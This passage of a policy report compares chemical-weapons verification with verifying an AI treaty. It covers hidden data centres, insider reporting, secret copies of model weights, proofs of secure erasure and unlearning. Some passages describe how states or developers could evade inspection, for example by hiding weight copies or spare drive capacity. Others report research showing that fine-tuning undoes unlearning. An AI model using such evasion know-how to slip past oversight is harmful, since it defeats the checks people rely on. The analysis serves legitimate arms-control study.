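Members have often had easier options. Britain invited the OPCW to Salisbury, and fact-finding teams went to Syria with the government's consent. An invitation doesn't always lead to a visit, though. Russia asked the OPCW to visit after the Navalny poisoning, but the visit fell through because Russia's conditions were stricter than other countries', according to the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, in TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*.

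Many accusations also concern chemicals used on a battlefield, and searching a building may do little to settle them. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, November 2026) accuses Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. It asks members to support an OPCW investigation into who is responsible, which is a different procedure from searching a building.

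*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that challenge inspections are useful and that governments have neglected them. A week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three sites. The paper argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and it questions their choice of one of the targets. Inspectors could have tested the claims about that site, but they could not have achieved the bombing's stated purpose of stopping the next attack.

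The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. In the treaty's early years, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, already feared that challenge inspections would lose credibility if members never used them. The Syrian case supports that fear, because members had ample grounds to request an inspection and never did.

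### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Under American and Russian pressure, President Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the Convention to avert Western air strikes (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations.

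The last of the declared chemicals left Syria by ship in June 2014. The crew of the American vessel *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The system worked well for the declared stock, even during a civil war.

Syria's declaration soon looked doubtful. An OPCW team spent years questioning Syrian officials about its gaps and contradictions, and by 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times. Samples from a military research centre contained traces of sarin and another nerve agent, VX, that Syria had not explained in its declaration.

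Meanwhile, the attacks continued. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation's staff had never formally accused a member of breaking the ban on use. Assad's government denied all such accusations. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Later that year, Arias said that Syria was still failing to declare its weapons and admit inspectors.

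Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. By then the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, the United Nations' record of a January 2026 Security Council meeting, gives Syria's count of eight OPCW deployments to 23 sites. The 2025 visits suggested that Syria should have declared at least two of the locations. Some of the sites still to be visited were in dangerous areas, and mines added to the risk.

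The large discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors reached several high-priority undeclared locations and found dozens of bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *OPCW* (2026) places the finds around Hama, Homs and Latakia. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) adds that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta.

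By its own count, Syria found 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. The authorities also detained 18 people, including senior officers and former weapons researchers, according to Karabacak (2026) in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*.

In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stock (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). The 42 bombs destroyed in August were the first declared chemical weapons in Syria whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*,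 2026).

The attacks in Syria left victims and contaminated ground, which showed that someone still had chemical weapons. Samples and interviews showed that Syria's declaration was wrong. But inspectors did not find the hidden munitions until a government that wanted them found had opened the sites, nearly 13 years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. That government has given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, according to Koblentz, and investigators are searching them for clues to what remains. Inspectors can therefore be fairly sure for a decade that a state is hiding something without being able to say where it is.

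### Looking for a hidden training site

In AI, the object most like an undeclared chemical plant is a secret data centre. Take the earlier example of a site with 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers. A common type of eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load:

2,500 × 10 kilowatts = 25 megawatts, before cooling.

A data center that draws 25 megawatts uses roughly as much power as 20,000 average American homes. Satellites can photograph its construction and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its waste heat. Grid operators know which customers draw that much power around the clock, but many factories do too. Images and power records would therefore give inspectors a list of places to ask about, but neither would prove that anyone had broken a rule.

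Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public sources, information from data-centre suppliers and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to their six layers of verification. A determined state could get around the first three, and inspections depend on the leads they provide. Baker and colleagues also warn that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites that would each stand out less. But they point out that hiding a building usually takes more contractors, any of whom might talk. The case for these methods rests more on reasoning and precedent than on measured detection rates.

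Chip records may be more useful, because few companies make the chips a hidden site would need. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. A hidden site with 20,000 of them would hold between 1.0 and 1.3% of that year's shipments. The records would have to be accurate to better than about 1% to expose it, and they would not include chips sold before tracking began. Spreading the chips over many buildings would not make them harder to detect this way, because the number unaccounted for would be the same.

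National intelligence services have a better record of finding secret programmes than international inspectors do. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from these services. Exiles and defectors have helped too. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

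Intelligence services can gather evidence without the suspected state's cooperation, but a government that wants to act on that evidence may have to persuade others without revealing its sources. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, because an international agency that could spy would create new risks for its own members. Countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on the work of stronger states. If the United States and China both joined the agreement, a third country might trust each to watch the other, because both would have a strong interest in doing so.

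### What insiders could report

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers credited publicly: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A secret project might manage with fewer researchers, but builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants would also notice signs of it.

Inspectors could interview some of these people and compare their accounts with each other and with the declaration. How well this works depends on how well the accomplices lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

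They also describe a whistleblower scheme designed for a state that watches its employees. The employer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Each employee would read the parts of the declaration about their work, on a screen that nobody else in the room can see. An employee who has never heard of a violation could still notice that the declared number of chips is wrong. The parties would agree beforehand what the inspectors may ask, to protect trade secrets.

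Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Each received 10 to 30% of the fines their tips helped bring about. Money can thus bring out reports of fraud, but these informants had American courts to protect them. Someone who exposes a secret government project may face prison, so Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum as well. To discourage false accusations, inspectors could pay only after independently confirming a report.

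A simple calculation shows why the number of insiders matters. Suppose 200 people know about a violation, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for AI:

Chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.13 = 87%.

The figure falls steeply for smaller groups:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year | In five years |
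|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

The assumption of independence makes these figures too optimistic. Colleagues share a workplace, a boss and often a set of loyalties, so whatever keeps one of them silent probably keeps the others silent too. Suppose there is an even chance that the security service has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the result for 200 people is very different:

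½ × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) ≈ ½ × 0.98 = 49%.

Managers can also divide the work so that most of the 200 never learn that it is illegal. If only 20 understand what they are part of, the 20-person row of the table applies. On the other hand, one resignation in protest may encourage others to speak.

Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink the workforce, leaving fewer potential informants. They raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove this behaviour, but anyone who did so would become a potential witness.

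### Looking for a hidden copy

Finding a copy of a model's weights is much harder. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips for several months, so they don't claim that their six layers of verification would find a file on a disk. A stored copy needs no special building or AI chips. A single eight-chip server running it would draw about as much power as an electric shower.

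Very few people may need to know about an undeclared copy. A thief working alone has no colleagues who could report it. A company that keeps an illicit reserve copy could tell only three trusted administrators. On the assumptions above, the chance of a report in any year would then be 3%, and probably lower in practice because the company would choose the three for their loyalty.

A challenge inspection would rarely help find an undeclared copy, since the accusing government has to say which buildings it wants searched, and learning where a particular disk is kept is the difficult part. Inspectors who found the disk could confirm that it held the model by comparing hashes, or by testing the model's answers if someone had altered the weights.

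As with Syria's sarin, investigators may be most likely to discover a copy when someone uses it. If the holder offers the model to customers, investigators can query it and run the statistical tests for derived models, but they may have nothing to test if the holder uses it only in private. They may still learn from access logs at the original site that somebody copied the weights. They would then be in roughly the OPCW's position before 2024, sure that something was missing but unable to find it.

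Even a cooperative new government would have less to offer inspectors than Syria's did. Inspectors can use production records to estimate how many bombs a factory made, then subtract those they have found. Copying a file requires no manufacturing, so there may be no such records, and finding one disk does not make it less likely that others exist. However, a hidden copy is only as capable as it was when someone made it, and running it for millions of users takes many chips.

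### Inspections that no state has to request

The AMC Insights proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual monitoring data trigger an inspection when governments are reluctant to accuse each other. They drew on a database of arms-control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. At a two-day workshop in April 2026, they analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

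Andersson Sundén and colleagues' clearest result is that who does the inspecting varies with the number of states in the treaty. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, and an international organisation provides the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation provides them 47.4% of the time. The team thinks this is because many states can't easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. International organisations also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

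The database also covers surveillance from a distance with satellites and similar equipment. Ten clauses forbid states to interfere with this surveillance, seven forbid them to hide things from it, and all 17 are in two-party treaties. An AI treaty with many members that protected satellite surveillance would therefore be new. The paper recommends such protection because much of the monitoring of power supplies and chips would probably depend on equipment that individual states own.

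These figures show what states have agreed to, which helps in judging what they might accept again. They don't show which mechanisms caught cheats. No figures accompany the remark about great-power patrons, which is the main argument for automatic triggers.

The proposal still has some force without it, because a trigger would spare accusers most of the risks that have put them off challenge inspections. No state would have to reveal a source or start a public quarrel. The price would be false alarms. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 data centres and checks each one daily, with a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest operator:

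1,000 × 365 × 0.1% = 365 false alarms a year.

The OPCW's members paid for only 210 industry inspections in 2026. An AI inspectorate could carry out fewer inspections by first asking the operator for an explanation, as under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and sending a team only if the answer is unsatisfactory. It could also keep the Convention's voting rule, so that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and a state with something to hide would have reason to argue for a high threshold.

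## Destroying stocks and proving deletion

A state must destroy the chemical weapons it has declared, including any found later, while OPCW inspectors watch. The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by 2023, years late and at enormous cost. An operator can delete a model's weights in seconds for almost nothing, but it is much harder for an inspector to determine what the deletion achieved.

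### What counts as destroyed

The Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons and making munitions permanently unusable. States choose their own methods but may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

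The treaty doesn't explain what "essentially" means. Walker, who worked on arms control for the British government for 35 years, reads the word as a practical test in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024). A chemist might be able to recover the arsenic from destroyed lewisite, a blister agent, and use it to make more, but starting from scratch would be easier. On this reading, destruction is good enough when the remains give a cheat no real advantage over someone who starts with nothing.

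US methods easily pass that test. At the Pueblo depot in Colorado, robots pierced, drained and washed each mustard shell and baked the casing at about 815°C. The plant diluted the mustard agent in hot water and used bacteria to break it down, which left mostly table salt and some heavy metals, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023). At Blue Grass in Kentucky, the plant mixed nerve agents with water and caustic soda, then sent the resulting liquid to Texas for incineration.

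### Following each shell to the scrapyard

Verification begins at the storage depot. Inspectors count the munitions, compare them with the declaration, and fit seals that would reveal any removal. They can pick any shell or container for sampling and attach a tamper-evident tag to it. The host may destroy a tagged item only as part of the agreed programme, and sampling must happen before the destruction operations end.

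The host gives the inspectors at least four hours' written notice of each shipment to the destruction plant, listing the types and quantities of weapons and any tagged items. At the plant, inspectors check that the shipment matches the notice. They have access throughout the active phase of destruction, which they monitor in person and with instruments installed on site. They follow the weapons into the process, check what comes out, and confirm that the plant has mutilated the metal parts. They also monitor the analysis of samples and can ask for more samples from any container. If a thousand rockets went in, a thousand ruined casings and a matching amount of treated liquid should come out.

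Inspectors did much the same on a small scale in Syria in August 2026. They confirmed that the stocks matched Syria's amended declaration before they verified the destruction of the 42 empty bombs, according to an automatic transcript of the Security Council meeting in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

Inspectors have spent a great deal of time watching chemical weapons being destroyed. OPCW (2023) gives the total destroyed since 1997 as 72,304.34 tonnes. *Destruction*, by India's national authority (NACWC), reports that eight states had declared these weapons and that the OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction facilities. The inspections took 236,150 inspector-days, or about 3.3 per tonne.

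### Deadlines and costs

The treaty set deadlines for destroying the most dangerous weapons, those based on Schedule 1 chemicals. Each state had to destroy at least 1% of its stock of them within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Negotiators staged the work to keep every state secure while the stockpiles shrank, and to build confidence through early progress.

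The United States should therefore have finished by 29 April 2007, the original deadline according to the CDC, the American public health agency. The treaty allowed extensions up to a limit of 15 years, which ended in April 2012. Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, missed that deadline too. Üzümcü (2024), who was running the OPCW at the time, recalls that members had no legal basis for a further extension. After long and sometimes fierce debates, they let the major possessors continue under additional transparency measures.

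Russia declared a chemical weapons stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and destroyed its last rocket on 7 July 2023, more than two months before its latest target date, according to *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023).

American officials once expected destroying the country's chemical weapons to take a few years and cost about $1.4 billion. The Salt Lake Tribune puts the final cost at close to $42 billion, or roughly $1.4 million per tonne. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) quotes an outside estimate of about $40 billion. Making the last plants safe to close would take two more years and cost another $2.5 billion, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Opposition from people living near the depots caused part of the delay. They feared what incinerators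 would release and blocked them in four states, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to find another method.

Other members could tolerate these delays because they knew where the remaining weapons were and the OPCW kept checking them. Delay would matter more for model weights, because each extra day gives the holder another chance to make an undetected copy.

Partial deletion also achieves very little. A state that has burned 45% of its sarin has 45% less of it. The company with 42 authorised copies of a controlled model would pass the same 45% milestone by wiping 19 of them, but it could still do everything it could before, because it can duplicate any remaining copy.

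### Four meanings of "deleted"

When a developer announces that it has deleted a model, the statement can mean four quite different things.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This device no longer holds the model | A proof of secure erasure, or shredding the device in front of inspectors | Memory that the inspectors don't know about |
| All declared copies are gone | The same checks for every entry in a verified inventory | A false check on any one device |
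| No copy exists anywhere | Custody records since training, searches, reports from insiders | One copy made at an unrecorded moment |
| Nobody can regain the capability | Controls on chips, training data and related models | Retraining, distillation or an independent discovery |

To show that all declared copies are gone, the developer needs an inventory that includes backups, derived models and training checkpoints. Suppose a developer deletes a model that took 130 days to train but keeps the checkpoint from day 129. It could recreate the finished model with one more day of training on the same chips, so deleting only the final file would fail Walker's test by a wide margin.

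Checking a declared device cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere, so the best evidence comes from the model's whole history. If a developer trained a model on a few sealed machines, under monitoring that both sides trusted, and never moved it elsewhere, inspectors could reasonably believe that deleting it there removed the last copy. They would have much less reason to believe this if the model had run in dozens of data centres for two years. As with Syria's declaration, they would be judging how consistent the evidence is, and a later discovery could prove them wrong.

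Even if every copy is gone, the developer may still know how to make the model again. With the same data, code and 20,000 chips, that would take another 130 days. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the same chips would need only about five days after three years:

130 days ÷ 3³ ≈ 4.8 days.

An agreement could also require developers to delete training data and code, but the researchers would remember most of the methods, and rivals may have found them independently. Whether anyone rebuilds the capability therefore depends mainly on who has enough chips and how inspectors let them use those chips.

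### Filling the memory with noise

Computer scientists have the best tools for proving the narrowest claim, that a particular device no longer holds the model. An ordinary delete command is weak evidence, because it usually removes only the file's directory entry and leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. A report from the device that it has overwritten the data isn't much better if the owner controls the software that produces the report.

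Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed proofs of secure erasure in 2010, for small embedded devices such as sensors. Their idea was to make the device store so much new data that no room remains for the old. With some adjustments for a larger machine, it works like this:

1. The inspectors establish how much memory the device has and cut every connection except the one to their own equipment.
2. They send fresh random data, enough to fill all of that memory apart from a small area for the program that runs the test.
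3. The device writes the random data over everything it holds.
4. The inspectors send a short secret key. The device uses it to compute a checksum over its entire memory and sends back the result.
5. The inspectors compare this with the checksum they computed from their own record of the random data.

The data must be random because a device can compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saves. It must be fresh so that the owner can't have stored it elsewhere in advance. The key comes last because a device that already had it could compute the checksum as the data arrived, without keeping the data. If the device has kept one terabyte of weights, it is missing one terabyte of the random data, and its chance of producing the right checksum is negligible.

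Take a data centre with 100 petabytes of storage that can receive 100 gigabytes of random data per second:

100 petabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Reading everything back at the same speed for the checksum would double the time. The inspectors could instead ask for small blocks chosen at random after the filling is complete. One terabyte is a hundred-thousandth of 100 petabytes, so they would need about 300,000 blocks for a 95% chance of detecting a terabyte left unfilled. At one megabyte each, those blocks total only 300 gigabytes. The inspectors also don't have to bring 100 petabytes of stored noise, because their equipment can generate the stream from a secret number and later regenerate any block for comparison.

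Filling the storage is the slow part. At 100 gigabytes per second, it takes more than a week and requires 80 10-gigabit-per-second links running at full speed, and the storage can't do other work in the meantime. If the inspectors attached generators directly to the racks and raised the combined rate tenfold, filling it would take about 28 hours.

The weakness is in the first step. The proof shows only that the device has filled the memory the inspectors know about, so any memory they have missed could still hold the model. Some hidden memory has an innocent purpose. Solid-state drives set aside spare capacity to replace worn-out cells, and ordinary commands can't reach it. If the spare capacity is 7%, a common figure, 100 petabytes of drives contain about 7 petabytes of it, enough for 7,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. Many drives have a built-in command that is supposed to clear these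 cells too, but the inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer that it works.

Shredding the drives removes that doubt and is much like the chemical procedure. The inspectors would check serial numbers, watch the drives enter the shredder, and inspect the fragments. Storing 100 petabytes would take 5,000 drives that hold 20 terabytes each. Even at $1,000 a drive, replacing them would cost $5 million, a tiny fraction of what the American chemical programme cost. But shredding does nothing about a drive that someone took home the month before. Unlike chemical weapons, which were expensive and dangerous to destroy, weights are easy to destroy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in knowing whether the inspectors have been given every copy.

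### Destroying the key instead

If a developer has only ever stored a model in encrypted form, it can make all the stored copies useless by destroying the key. A 256-bit key, which is a common length, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need around 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Destroying the key also disables backups the developer has forgotten and encrypted copies a thief has taken.

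Inspectors then have to establish that nobody kept a copy of the key, which is only 32 bytes long and fits on a scrap of paper. The evidence is reasonably good if a tamper-resistant device generated the key and never released it, and inspectors watch the device being shredded. If the developer or a government could have exported the key at any point, inspectors have to trust its claim that it kept no copy.

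Splitting the key between the host and the inspectorate would improve the evidence, because the inspectorate can destroy its own part and be certain it has done so. Two rival states could use the same arrangement to delete their models at the same time, which would ease each state's fear of giving up its models first.

The arrangement does not cover weights that someone copied while they were decrypted for use on a chip. It therefore has to be in place before the model is first used, and inspectors need reason to believe that no readable copy left the protected hardware.

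In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a way to encrypt a message in quantum states so that the recipient can later prove they have deleted it. The recipient makes a particular measurement, which destroys the information needed to read the message and produces a result that the sender can check. The proof works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

Model weights are ordinary bits, which anyone can read and copy without disturbing them. Putting an existing file into quantum form would not prove that earlier copies had been deleted, and the weights would have to be converted back to ordinary bits before today's AI chips could use them. Storing a terabyte at one quantum bit per ordinary bit would also take 8 trillion quantum bits, far more than any existing machine can hold.

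### What regulators have accepted as proof

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been ordering companies to delete algorithms since 2019. These companies had obtained or used people's data improperly, and the FTC wanted to stop them from keeping the benefit.

| Company | Year of order | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
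| Everalbum, a photo storage service | 2021 | Certain users' photos, the facial data extracted from them, and models developed with them |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Data collected from children without their parents' consent, and algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Images from its facial recognition system, and algorithms developed with them |
| Avast, a security software company | 2024 | Browsing data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms derived from it |
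| Gravy Analytics, a location data broker | 2025 | Past location data and products developed with it, with some exceptions |

The orders cover more than the original files. Cambridge Analytica had to delete work derived even partly from the Facebook data, a requirement that resembles a treaty rule covering derived models. Rite Aid had to instruct other companies to delete material it had shared with them.

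The usual proof of deletion is a sworn written statement, which is much simpler than anything cryptographers have designed. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to delete the affected models and confirm this under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand records and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of an order, but in these cases it did not require a proof of secure erasure or have inspectors watch the deletion.

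The Cambridge Analytica case shows the limits of such assurances. After learning in 2015 that the consultancy had obtained its users' data, Facebook demanded that the consultancy delete the data and accepted its assurance that it had done so. In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies still existed. Lying under oath to a federal agency is riskier than lying in a private assurance to Facebook, but the main evidence both times was the company's own word. Cambridge Analytica had also gone bankrupt by the time of the FTC's order.

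Sworn statements probably work fairly well for companies like these. A named executive risks prosecution, former employees can report a lie, and keeping an old face-recognition model is seldom worth the risk. A government that secretly keeps its best military model faces none of these pressures, since its own courts are unlikely to prosecute the official who signs. These orders show that regulators can define and impose a duty to delete models, but they provide no evidence that anyone can verify deletion by an unwilling state.

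### Converting a factory and converting a model

The Convention allows states to convert some chemical weapons factories to peaceful uses instead of demolishing them. According to India's national authority, states declared 97 factories, of which 74 were destroyed and 23 converted. Supporters of an AI agreement might similarly hope to remove the dangerous capability from a model and keep the rest.

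OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* gives the treaty's strict conditions for conversion. A state must first make the factory inactive, which includes disconnecting equipment and blocking pipes. It must then destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from those of an ordinary plant. The converted plant may never handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and may make other highly toxic ones only if the Executive Council finds no risk.

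For ten years after conversion, inspectors can enter the plant at any time, observe everything and take samples. Walker recounts that Russia objected to any checks after that, while other Council members wanted modest ones. In 2012 they agreed on at least one more inspection and five more years of monitoring. Even after the equipment had been broken up, members did not treat a conversion as permanent until many years had passed.

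For an AI model, the counterpart to destroying a stockpile is unlearning. A developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology, but keeps its other skills. One common method scrambles the model's internal signals whenever that subject comes up. The model then scores close to chance on tests of the subject, and an inspector who only asked it questions would probably conclude that the knowledge was gone.

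Further training often restores capabilities that unlearning had suppressed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues found that leading unlearning methods could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning, while a full training run takes many thousands. This kind of unlearning is more like closing a factory than converting it, because the equipment is still inside.

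A more durable approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering caused no loss in unrelated skills, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

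That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is a modest amount of training. By the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would finish that in under nine hours. The experiment showed that the models withstood that much training, but not how much more they could withstand. A determined group would also need to obtain suitable text, which may be the harder part.

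Filtering can't help with a model that already exists, unless the developer retrains it from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues tested an alternative. They first suppressed the unwanted skill in the usual way, then damaged a copy of the model with random noise and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The copy learns the suppressed model's behavior but inherits less of the skill that remains hidden in that model's weights. In their tests, the copy resisted relearning the skill about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute.

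In December 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported a method that steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a designated part of a model's weights during training. The developer later sets that part to zero to remove the knowledge. Restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The models tested were very small compared with leading ones, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well at full scale.

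These results suggest that lasting removal is possible in part, but costs nearly as much as making a new model. The parties could sensibly adopt Walker's test and treat a capability as removed if restoring it takes about as many resources as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Inspectors could check this by fine-tuning a copy with a generous budget. The developer would also have to delete the original weights, which brings back all the problems of proving deletion.

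The other large difference is in monitoring. Inspectors could return to a converted factory for more than a decade because it stayed where it was, but anyone who has a converted model's weights can copy them elsewhere and retrain the model unobserved. For a model that stays on its developer's monitored servers, the parties could require the same kind of long follow-up as for factories. If the developer publishes the weights, the removal has to permanently withstand retraining by anyone who downloads them.

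### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights puts all copies beyond the reach of any deletion order. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." By contrast, when a US export order in June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to two models that Anthropic hosted itself, the company switched them off for all customers worldwide.

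In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. The company later released many of its models openly, and by March 2025 it was counting more than a billion downloads of the Llama family. Many of those must have been repeat downloads by the same users and automated systems, but no inspectorate could trace even a small fraction of them.

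Taking an open-weight model off the main download sites may still reduce everyday misuse, because casual users would find it harder to get, companies would stop building products on it, and cloud providers could refuse to run it. But it would do little against people who already have the file or are willing to look for it, and those are the people an agreement would most need to stop.

The Convention makes an exception for weapons that states can't reasonably recover. Members don't have to declare chemical weapons that they dumped at sea before 1985, or that they buried on their own territory before 1977 and have left buried. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exemption for models published before it took effect, and would instead restrict new releases and large-scale use. Unlike shells on the seabed, which rust and which few people could retrieve, a published model doesn't degrade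 and is easy to copy, though newer models will eventually outperform it.

The decision to publish weights deserves more scrutiny than almost any other decision about a model because, unlike a decision to keep them private, it can't be reversed. If tests after publication reveal a dangerous capability, the developer can warn people and release a safer version, but it can't recall the old one. An agreement that relies on deletion therefore needs a rule about testing before release.

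### The recipes that remained

Defenders of a deletion regime can reply that chemical disarmament wasn't final either, since the states that gave up their weapons kept the knowledge and the industry to make more. Walker says the Convention has two phases for this reason. Members first destroy the weapons and factories, then monitor industry indefinitely so that the weapons don't return. By that standard, deleting a model is worthwhile even though its developer could train it again, if inspectors would detect the training.

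Monitoring is a good answer to the objection that the developer could regain the capability, because other states would have some chance of detecting a new training run. The same reasoning applies to a destroyed nerve agent plant, although monitoring for AI training would have to become more sensitive as training methods improve.

The reply is much less convincing about hidden copies. Turning a recipe for sarin into a weapon takes skills learned through practice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built plant, yet the sarin it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was impure. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that year that states could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because practical skills fade when nobody uses them and designers retire. A hidden copy of a model's weights contains the trained skill itself, which doesn't fade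 and which a computer can use at once.

Hidden chemical weapons also deteriorate. Walker notes that inspectors may find old munitions rusted or leaking, their contents partly decayed, and that even usable ones may be dangerous to handle. Someone who hides a model's weights can check the file against its hash every few years, replace the disk when necessary, and still have an exact copy decades later. The copy's value would decline only as other models overtook it. If an agreement stopped the development of more capable models, a hidden copy of the best existing model would keep its advantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

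## Controlling the chips that copies run on

A hidden copy of a model's weights can stay usable for decades, but it can't run without suitable hardware. A nerve agent recipe is similarly useless without ingredients, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in them. An AI agreement could adapt these trade restrictions to computer chips.

### Trade in precursors

The Convention's trade rules depend on a chemical's schedule. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. The recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third country. Since April 2000, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, except in products with only low concentrations of them. A British company can therefore sell thiodiglycol to an ink manufacturer in India but not to one in Egypt, which has not joined the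 Convention.

Schedule 3 chemicals are too common for a ban of this kind. Before a company ships them to a non-member, the exporting state must obtain an end-use certificate from the receiving government. That government promises in the certificate that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be re-exported, and lists the quantities, intended uses, and users' names and addresses.

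These rules give governments a reason to join the Convention, because countries outside it lose suppliers. They also depend on honest paperwork. In the 1980s, before the Convention existed, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with thiodiglycol, which Iraq turned into mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. In 1985, exporting countries responded to Iraq's purchases by forming the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that coordinate export licences. It covers some chemicals that the Convention's schedules don't list, and equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors.

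### Why chips are the closest counterpart

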